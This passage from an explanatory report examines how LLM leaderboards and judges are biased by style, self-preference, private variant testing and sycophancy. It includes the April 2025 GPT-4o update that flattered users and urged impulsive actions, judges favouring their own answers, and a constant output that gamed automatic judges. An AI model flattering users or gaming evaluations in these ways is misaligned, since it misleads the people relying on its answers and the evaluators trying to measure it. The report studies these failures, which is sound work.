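| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model, a version of ChatGPT, stayed first. On the harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh. Formatting moved Opus more than length did, even though length has the larger coefficient. This is possible because the size of a correction also depends on how far a model's style differs from its opponents'.

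Scale AI also adopted style control for its own ranking based on user preferences, described in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

### Adding emojis and tone

By 2025 Arena's staff had noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, so *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended style control to the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive, with instructions to ignore the subject and the user's messages.

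Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative, and even very negative answers beat them in 54% of votes. Arena suggests this last result comes from users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them and are disappointed if it stays polite. Positive tone still had a strong effect when the team removed length and markdown from the regression, leaving only emojis and tone. With all the features included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

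The win rates by tone don't separate the effect of tone from the strength of the models. If the strongest models of early 2025 were also the most cheerful, very positive answers would win often even if voters were indifferent to tone. The regression accounts for this by estimating each model's strength along with the effect of tone, but it still relies on one language model to label answers as "friendly" or "neutral".

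### Arena-Hard: choosing prompts that separate models

Adjusting an existing benchmark's scores with a regression doesn't make easy prompts more informative. Many prompts on Arena are greetings or simple requests that any recent chatbot handles well, so an evaluation based on them needs a huge number of votes to tell good models apart. Li and colleagues, who worked with Arena's founders at Berkeley, wanted a small automatic benchmark that could distinguish good models with 500 prompts, for about $20 per model.

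To build the Arena-Hard benchmark, researchers started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and anything not in English. A program then grouped the prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world relevance. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. Game development and mathematical proofs scored high, while topics such as "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low.

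The result, Arena-Hard-Auto, compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The judge, again GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution and then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges every pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these into a score. The researchers estimate the margin of error by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the judgements at random many times, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the score changes.

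The paper also proposes two measures of benchmark quality. Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. Agreement with confidence compares the benchmark's ranking with Arena's. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings separate the two with confidence and in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking can't separate them. The agreement is the average score, so a benchmark with seven pairs scoring 1, one scoring −1 and two scoring 0 would have an agreement of $(7-1)/10$, or 60%.

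| | Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Spearman correlation with Arena | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The three benchmarks have nearly equal Spearman correlations, but the other two rows show that MT-Bench, with its 80 questions, could not confidently distinguish most of the models, even though it put them in roughly the right order. This limitation matters a great deal to a developer comparing two versions of one model.

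However, the agreement figures don't quite fit the definition. Undecided pairs score zero, so agreement should never exceed separability, but Arena-Hard has 90.9% agreement and 87.4% separability. The team probably left out pairs that Arena itself cannot separate.

High separability doesn't make a benchmark valid either. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would be extremely consistent, and its confidence intervals would be narrow for that reason. Li and colleagues therefore applied style control to Arena-Hard as well, with the same four features that Arena uses. Compared with style-controlled votes on Arena's hard prompts, this raised the Spearman correlation from 0.949 to 0.986. (The headline claim of 98.6% agreement refers to this comparison. Against Arena's ordinary English ranking, the figure was 93.2%.)

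They also tried to cheat their own benchmark by changing the instructions to Llama 3.1 70B:

| Instruction to the model | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use more markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Use no markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail gained nine points under the ordinary scoring and nothing after the correction, so the researchers conclude that developers can't game the controlled score through length or markdown. But the markdown row suggests that the correction can also go too far. The judge gave almost no reward for the extra markdown, yet the correction still took seven points off relative to the model with no special instruction. This may be unfair to models that tend to use bullet points.

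### What the corrections leave in place

Removing a reward for length does nothing to add a reward for being right. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined what LLM judges reward when they have clear criteria in front of them. They used Arena-Hard with a modified prompt, which asked the judge for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. It gave no weights. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between the overall score and each criterion was:

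| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

The figure for style is striking but hard to interpret, because the same judge gave all the scores in the same reply. The judge's overall preference for one answer might have raised that answer's style score.

In their second experiment, the researchers avoided this problem by taking all the answers of the best-scoring model in their set and altering them in one way at a time. For the "wrong" version, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by saying that something never holds when it always does. GPT-4o-mini did the other rewrites, with instructions to keep the factual claims. Making the answers factually wrong lowered the benchmark score by 13%, compressing them as much as possible lowered it by 63%,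 and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

A human panel might well have produced the same ranking, since people would also dislike an obnoxious assistant and many would miss a single false statement in a long answer. The judge in this experiment was GPT-4o-mini, chosen to save money, and a stronger model may catch more errors. Even so, a benchmark that deducts about five times as much for brevity as for a major factual mistake is a poor guide for anyone who cares about accuracy. Length control would reduce the penalty for brevity without increasing the penalty for errors.

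Feuer and colleagues then compared judges' preferences with tests that have answer keys. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Arena's ratings, but at only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of questions with known answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. The team also combined 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following and safety into SOS-Bench, which has 152,380 test items, and concluded that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with any of the three. Eight models are a small sample, and a preference benchmark is supposed to measure something different from a knowledge test. But papers on new training methods often reported only judges' preferences as evidence of better reasoning, accuracy or safety.

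In October 2024 Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reported that a constant, uninformative output could reach high win rates on automatic benchmarks with LLM judges. More ordinary changes also affect such judges. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o changed its choice in 39.4% of cases when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% of held-out tests when they changed the length. GPT-4o is an old model, so these figures may not apply to current judges.

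### Judges that prefer their own answers

Self-preference is harder to correct than length because nobody can count it in the text of an answer. The first measurements in 2023 were inconclusive. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that when GPT-4 Turbo judged Arena-Hard, it ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's slightly lower. Dubois and colleagues ran AlpacaEval with three different judge models and got the same ranking each time. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, compared with the 32.7% it got from GPT-4 Turbo, but it still ranked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus above itself.

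*Self-Preference of AI Judges*, which Arena published in September 2026, found a much larger effect: LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than human voters choose those same responses. For example, if voters chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the same model would choose them in 68% when acting as judge. Comparing judges with human voters is useful because a judge that often picks its own answers may just be a strong model whose answers deserve to win.

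But a gap between judge and voters needn't come from favouritism. Puig-Hall and Oozeer (2026) point out that a judge is unreliable on any question it can't answer correctly. It may vote for its own wrong answer because it repeats the mistake when judging, and it might have voted for another model's answer with the same mistake. They propose measuring how often this happens and subtracting it, which they estimate could remove 89.6% of the measurement error. Self-preference also depends on the task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising text to meet instructions that can be checked, and found little or no self-preference. Arena's prompts are mostly open-ended, which leaves far more room for taste.

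Disguising who wrote an answer reduces judges' self-preference only up to a point. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) replaced a few words in each answer with synonyms, and self-preference fell. When they removed the stylistic differences more completely, self-preference returned. This may be because a judge favours the content of its own answers as well as their wording, in which case controlling for style would not remove the bias. For now, using several judges is more practical. In Li and colleagues' tests, combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias and raised the correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.93 to 0.965.

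### Is style part of quality?

A good objection to correcting for length and formatting is that people may prefer long, well-formatted answers because they are better. Numbered steps are easier to follow while cooking or repairing a bicycle, and a confused student often needs a longer explanation. A ranking that removes these advantages no longer describes what users want. LMSYS accepted this point and published rankings with and without the correction, saying that for human preference "it's not just what you say, but how you say it".

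The uncorrected ranking is probably more useful to a company choosing a chatbot for the public, since its customers will read the answers with their original length and formatting. Someone who plans to feed the answers into another program, or to specify the format in the prompt, is better served by the corrected ranking. Publishing the corrected ranking also improves developers' incentives, because on an uncorrected leaderboard they can raise a model's score by adding bullet points, which is much easier than improving the model.

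Users also disagree about style. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025), a preliminary economics paper based on Arena data, found that users' tastes differ mainly over features such as readability, verbosity, tone and formatting. Style control uses one length effect for everybody. If half the voters like long answers and half dislike them equally, the estimated effect will be close to zero, and the correction will do almost nothing for either half.

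The more serious difficulty is that a regression sees the length of an answer but not how good it is. Suppose that voters care nothing about length as such, but that they like answers which show the working, and that showing the working takes more words. Longer answers will then win more often, and the regression will report a length effect. In symbols, let $u$ be the difference in quality between two particular answers, beyond the general difference between the models, and suppose that it rises with the difference in length as $u = \delta z + \text{noise}$. A regression that leaves out $u$ will estimate roughly

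$$\hat\gamma \approx \gamma + \delta$$

where $\gamma$ is the true effect of length and $\delta$ is the part that comes from quality. Arena's figure of 0.249 could be mostly one or mostly the other, and more votes of the same kind would not settle it. If $\delta$ is large, style control takes credit away from models that write long answers for good reasons. LMSYS gives a similar example in its own list of limitations, namely step-by-step explanations of reasoning problems, which could increase both length and quality.

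Liu (2026) tested how well style predicts the winner in about 98,000 Arena votes. A model using only eleven surface features, including word count, formatting and hedging, ranked a random winning answer above a random losing one 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Because stronger models might simply write longer answers, Liu then looked only at contests between models of nearly equal overall strength. The figure fell to 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on which models were competing, and the coefficient for word count shrank by 76%.

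Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner among top models is too strong, because the predictor gets only 58.5% where coin-flipping gets 50%. The comparison with model identity is also unfair, because Liu selected contests between models of nearly equal strength, where identity was bound to predict little. This selection removes differences between models but leaves $\delta$ unchanged, since two models that are equal on average can still give a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, and the better answer may be the longer one. The drop in the word-count coefficient does suggest that a good part of the raw length effect came from stronger models writing more.

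Dubois and colleagues came closer to a real experiment by prompting the same model to be verbose or concise. Claude 2.1's length-controlled win rate still rose from 18.2% under the concise prompt to 30.3% under the verbose one. But the prompt changes the content as well as the length, so the remaining gap could be leftover bias or useful detail. Separating the two would require showing randomly chosen users the same content at different lengths and with different formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such randomised trials, but the 2025 analysis of tone again relied on observed votes.

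## 2025: Competing for rank on the Arena leaderboard

By 2025, companies were quoting Arena ratings when they launched new models. On 5 April, Meta released its Llama 4 models and announced that an "experimental chat version" of one, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417 on Arena (then called LMArena), according to the launch text reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Meta gave developers a different version of Maverick to download.

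### Llama 4 Maverick

The version on Arena was called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. When users began asking about it, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, known as battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers than usual, with frequent emoticons. Arena's regressions link these traits to winning votes, and the model was among those that fell when Arena adjusted for length, formatting and tone.

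LMArena then added the version Meta had released. It ranked 32nd by 11 April, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. AI News lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro among the older models that outperformed it. The two versions of Maverick may have differed in more than style, so the drop doesn't measure how much length and emoticons raised the model's rank.

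Meta said it had optimised the experimental version "for conversationality" and often tries out different versions of a model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled this one as experimental. But Meta had not mentioned that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", apologised to users, and changed its submission rules.

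### Testing many variants in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, written mostly by researchers at Cohere, puts the Llama 4 launch in a wider context. Cohere's own models compete on Arena, and the researchers began looking into the site after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer battles than commercial rivals did. The data covers about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers, mostly from January 2024 to April 2025.

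Arena removes private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the site itself between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company. By this count, Meta tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 launch and Google tested 10. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on Arena's leaderboard for image understanding. The researchers acknowledge that some attributions may be wrong, since a model can misidentify its maker.

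Private testing lets a company submit many variants, compare their ratings and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that this inflates ratings, because the highest of several noisy measurements is probably an overestimate. The researchers simulated this effect using variants with an average rating of 1200. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty, and the paper does not explain the difference.

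In its published reply, Arena objected that the simulation was unrelated to Arena because the researchers had chosen the spread of the ratings themselves. It estimated the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

A rough calculation can test both claims. Suppose first that all 27 variants are equally good, so that their ratings differ only by chance. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of 27 will on average land about $2\sigma$ above the mean. The size of $\sigma$ depends on the number of votes $n$ that each variant receives. Against opponents of similar strength, leaving aside ties and any uncertainty about the opponents' ratings, it is

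$$\sigma \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ points}$$

| Votes per variant | $\sigma$ | Expected lead of the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 3.5 points | 7 points |

Arena's estimate assumes 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The same formula gives about 14 points for that case, close to Arena's 11. Testing ten equally good variants would yield a 100-point gain by luck alone only if each variant had fewer than 30 votes, so Arena is right that chance could not produce the 100-point figure under its normal procedures.

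Fresh votes also reduce the part of the winner's score that came from luck. If the score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and those votes stay in the calculation, the error falls to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes and to about 2 points after 9,000.

But variants usually differ in quality. Suppose that voters' true preference for them varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each variant receives 1,000 votes. The highest-scoring of the 27 will then be about 46 points above the average. By the formula for regressional Goodhart, about 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck, so its lead over the average will fall to about 35 points when it is scored on new votes.

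Arena regards that lasting gain as a benefit, since a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is fair if the variant that voters like most is also the best one for other users. If it only has the most appealing style, the company has used the votes to fit its model to Arena's visitors. This was probably the case with the experimental Maverick. Its style matched what voters are known to reward, so more votes would most likely have confirmed its high rating.

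Cohere also ran a small test on the real site. It submitted two identical copies of one of its models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap. They do, and a 17-point gap is about what chance would produce. But a company could still move up four places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score, at least until more votes arrived. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions, but this is only one comparison.

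The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls private testing an unstated policy that favoured a few companies, and reports no private tests by academic labs. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. In the same reply, however, Arena promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test multiple variants, which a smaller lab could easily have missed in the earlier version.

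### Who receives the prompts and votes

Companies get data from Arena as well as a rating. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that visitors send to the model, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers can ask Arena for only 20% of the data from their battles. The more often a model appears, the more its developer can learn about what visitors ask.

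*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google's received 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9%. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

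Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, and that the paper's figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two sides barely disagree about the numbers, since the paper's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%. As for the unequal exposure, Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that the biggest labs often have several of them. More battles make a rating more precise but don't in themselves raise it, so any advantage has to come from the data from those battles.

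Repeated prompts make that data more useful. Among the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates within the same month cut the number of prompts by about a fifth on average. This repetition somewhat weakens the argument that models can't learn Arena's test in advance, although most prompts are still new.

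To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, differing only in the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult Arena prompts from 2024.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
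|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the paper's headline gain of 112%, while scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. The researchers did not try to find the best training settings, so a company that did might gain more.

Arena objected that the experiment has no bearing on its own ratings, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a language model as judge, with no human votes. This objection is too strong, since Li and colleagues had presented Arena-Hard as a close substitute for Arena's votes. But a benchmark that ranks existing models correctly can still overstate how much one model gains from a particular kind of training. If the new training data taught the model a style that GPT-4o rates highly, human voters might reward that style less than GPT-4o does.

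The flat MMLU scores are weaker evidence of overfitting than the paper suggests. Practice in open-ended conversation is unlikely to help much with exam questions, and InstructGPT scored worse on several public benchmarks even as it became much more useful to OpenAI's customers. A better test would use conversations from somewhere other than Arena. If the model improved on those too, Arena's data would be good training data, and the complaint would be about who has access to it.

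### Models that stop appearing

Arena had officially retired 47 models, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, usually without notice to their developers. This affected 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source ones, compared with 80% of commercial models, a modest bias against open models.

Retiring a model can distort ratings if visitors' prompts change afterwards. Non-English conversations grew from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model unusually good at Russian but retired early would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts. Bradley–Terry ratings link all models through shared opponents, so its outdated results would also affect the ratings of models still on the site.

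The researchers simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Retiring one model halfway through, just as the second task became more common, changed the final ranking. But the researchers had given the models very uneven abilities (one beat another 90% of the time on the first task and only 20% on the second), so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but gives little indication of how large it is on Arena. In its reply, Arena agreed to mark clearly which models it had retired.

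### Two votes out of 57,477

Even if every company had equal access, the top of the leaderboard could depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leading model. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so their method works as follows:

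1. Fit Bradley–Terry ratings to all the votes.
2. Estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two closely ranked models.
3. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead.
4. Fit the ratings again, to confirm that the order has really changed.

Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 Arena votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, it had lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and a StripedHyena model (ranked 45th).

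The Bradley–Terry formula explains how two votes can matter so much. Removing one loss raises a model's rating by roughly

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{p}{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)} \text{ points}$$

where $p$ is the model's predicted chance of winning the comparison it lost, and the sum runs over all its comparisons. A loss to a much weaker opponent, with $p$ close to 1, counts about twice as much as a loss to an equal. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes and $p_i(1-p_i)$ averages 0.2, so the sum is 1,000. Removing two losses with $p = 0.95$ then raises its rating by a third of a point. The margin of error on the same rating would be about 11 points either way. Two votes can change the leader only if the top two models are practically tied.

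The human votes for MT-Bench were much more robust. Putting Claude-v1 ahead of GPT-4 required removing 92 of the 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is due to carefully written questions and expert raters. The six models being compared also differed widely in strength, which is probably at least as important.

The researchers also applied their method to basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed which team ranked first. Basketball has no careless voters or vague prompts, so a first place that depends on a few results is not in itself a sign of bad votes.

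To change the leader by removing just two votes, the researchers had to select them from 57,477 for their effect on the ranking. When they instead removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. Arena's published ranks also take margins of error into account. Under that rule, changing the top of the ranking required removing 29 votes, which added another model to the group in first place.

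Voters can also manipulate the ranking deliberately. Min and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Arena uses bot detection and limits votes per internet address to make this harder.

A company that wants to announce that its model is number one may care a great deal about a narrow lead on Arena, even though such a lead means very little for anyone choosing a model. This gives the company one reason to test another variant.

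### Arena's current rules and customers

Arena's rules, last updated in April 2026, would prohibit a repeat of the Llama 4 case. The leaderboard lists only models that the public can use. A company that wants a score just before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. The model must also stay available for at least 30 days.

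Companies may still test several variants of an unreleased model, withdraw any of them, and receive the results privately. If they later release a model that they have tested anonymously, Arena labels its score preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. The fresh votes correct for the part of the gain that came from luck, but companies can still benefit from choosing the variant that suits Arena's voters best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended that Arena publish the score of every variant and set a strict limit on their number, for example three at a time. Arena's current rules do neither. Arena also gives companies conversation data from private tests to help them improve their models, so testing more variants can still get them more data.

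Arena has become more open in other respects. It publishes a list of retired models, a log of changes to its methods since July 2025, and its ranking code, called Arena-Rank. Arena says anyone can now audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check how the ratings are calculated, but Arena releases only part of its data, so they can't recompute the whole leaderboard or see how many private variants came before a winning model.

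Arena also depends financially on companies it ranks. As a university project, it received grants and donations from backers including Google's data-science platform Kaggle, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekâ testlerinin kalbi şirketleşiyor*. It became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. When LMArena (2026) announced $150 million in new funding in January, it said its revenue came from AI labs and other businesses, and that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI. Roof and Drew, reporting for The Information, also name Microsoft as a customer. Annualised revenue grew from $30 million to $100 million between December 2025 and June 2026. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

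LMArena has a financial reason to keep rules that its largest customers like, such as generous private testing. It also says that customers use its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences", so it is selling companies help in appealing to the kind of people whose votes decide the ranking. Changing votes or ratings for paying customers is a less realistic concern because it would put the whole business at risk, and there is no public evidence that these customers get better ranks.

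## 2025–2026: User approval and sycophancy

Like votes on Arena, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in OpenAI's ChatGPT measure user approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released a model whose training included a new reward based on these ratings, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with, praises or validates a user at the expense of accuracy or candour. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object that the word implies a motive, which they say language models lack. They prefer "complacent", but "sycophancy" remains the usual term.

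### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI tried to limit the damage on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

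A shorter first post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer post explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including the thumbs-up reward, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

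Suppose the main reward signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while an added reward based on users' clicks scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If clicks make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer leads by $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.06$. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.08, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

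OpenAI's checks before the launch gave mixed results. Offline tests, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

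The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. It compared models by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people approve of flattering answers, training on their approval makes flattery more common, and a test that counts approval scores the more flattering model higher.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. The first post promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This might catch flattery that people tire of, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval.

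The episode is good evidence that approval can hide sycophancy, since users in the A/B test seemed to like a model that OpenAI withdrew days later. It is weaker evidence that the thumbs-up reward caused the problem, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, several things had changed at once, and neither post compares the model with and without the new reward.

### When preference training increases agreement

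Researchers had suspected before this episode that preference data causes sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) identified the conditions under which training on such preferences makes a model agree with users more.

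Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Before RLHF, the model agrees with probability $p$.
2. RLHF rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
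3. Let $m_A$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_C$ the average over the corrections, with each answer weighted by its original probability. The new probability of agreement is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_A}{p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_C}$$

4. This is higher than $p$ exactly when $m_A > m_C$. If training is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so agreement increases when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

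Suppose a model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1 while every correction gets 0. With $\beta = 1$, $m_A$ is 2.72 and $m_C$ is 1, so agreement rises to 40%. With $\beta = 2$, it rises to 65%. A model that started at 1% would reach only 3% with $\beta = 1$. In this account, RLHF amplifies a model's existing tendency to agree, so it adds little agreement to a model that sticks to the facts whatever the user believes.

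A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula sets the difference between two answers' rewards equal to the log-odds that raters prefer one to the other. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can open a gap between the two groups. Agreeing answers therefore have the higher average reward when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P}{1-P}\right] > 0$$

where $P$ is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair.

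This isn't quite the same as raters choosing agreement more often than not. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth, which is absurd, wins 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are about −0.1 (0.41 for each ordinary answer and −4.60 for the absurd one), so weak training would make the model agree less.

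The result assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Strong training can also reverse the direction, because $e^{\beta r}$ gives enormous weight to a few answers with very high rewards.

Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it. The conjecture is worth testing because ChatGPT's thumbs-up button and Arena's votes both collect ratings from the person who wrote the prompt.

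The experiment tested public reward models on factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. When best-of-n selection chose from more answers, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

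Given the reward gap, the selection result was almost mathematically guaranteed, except that the researchers had measured the gap on a different model's answers and it might not have carried over. The 30–40% figure is more informative because it shows that these reward models often favour a user's mistake, though they favour the correction on most prompts. The experiment did not measure human raters' choices, so it doesn't test how those choices shape the rewards.

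Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_A}{m_C}$$

If the formula gives a negative number, there is no penalty. In the example above with $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 1, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage and keeps agreement at 20%. They prove that this penalty makes the smallest change to the trained model that prevents an increase in agreement.

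They did not try the penalty in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. To use it, a developer would need to know which beliefs are false and have a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply their views instead of stating them, and training against an imperfect detector can teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes. The penalty also does not address agreement that was present before RLHF.

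### How early sycophancy appears

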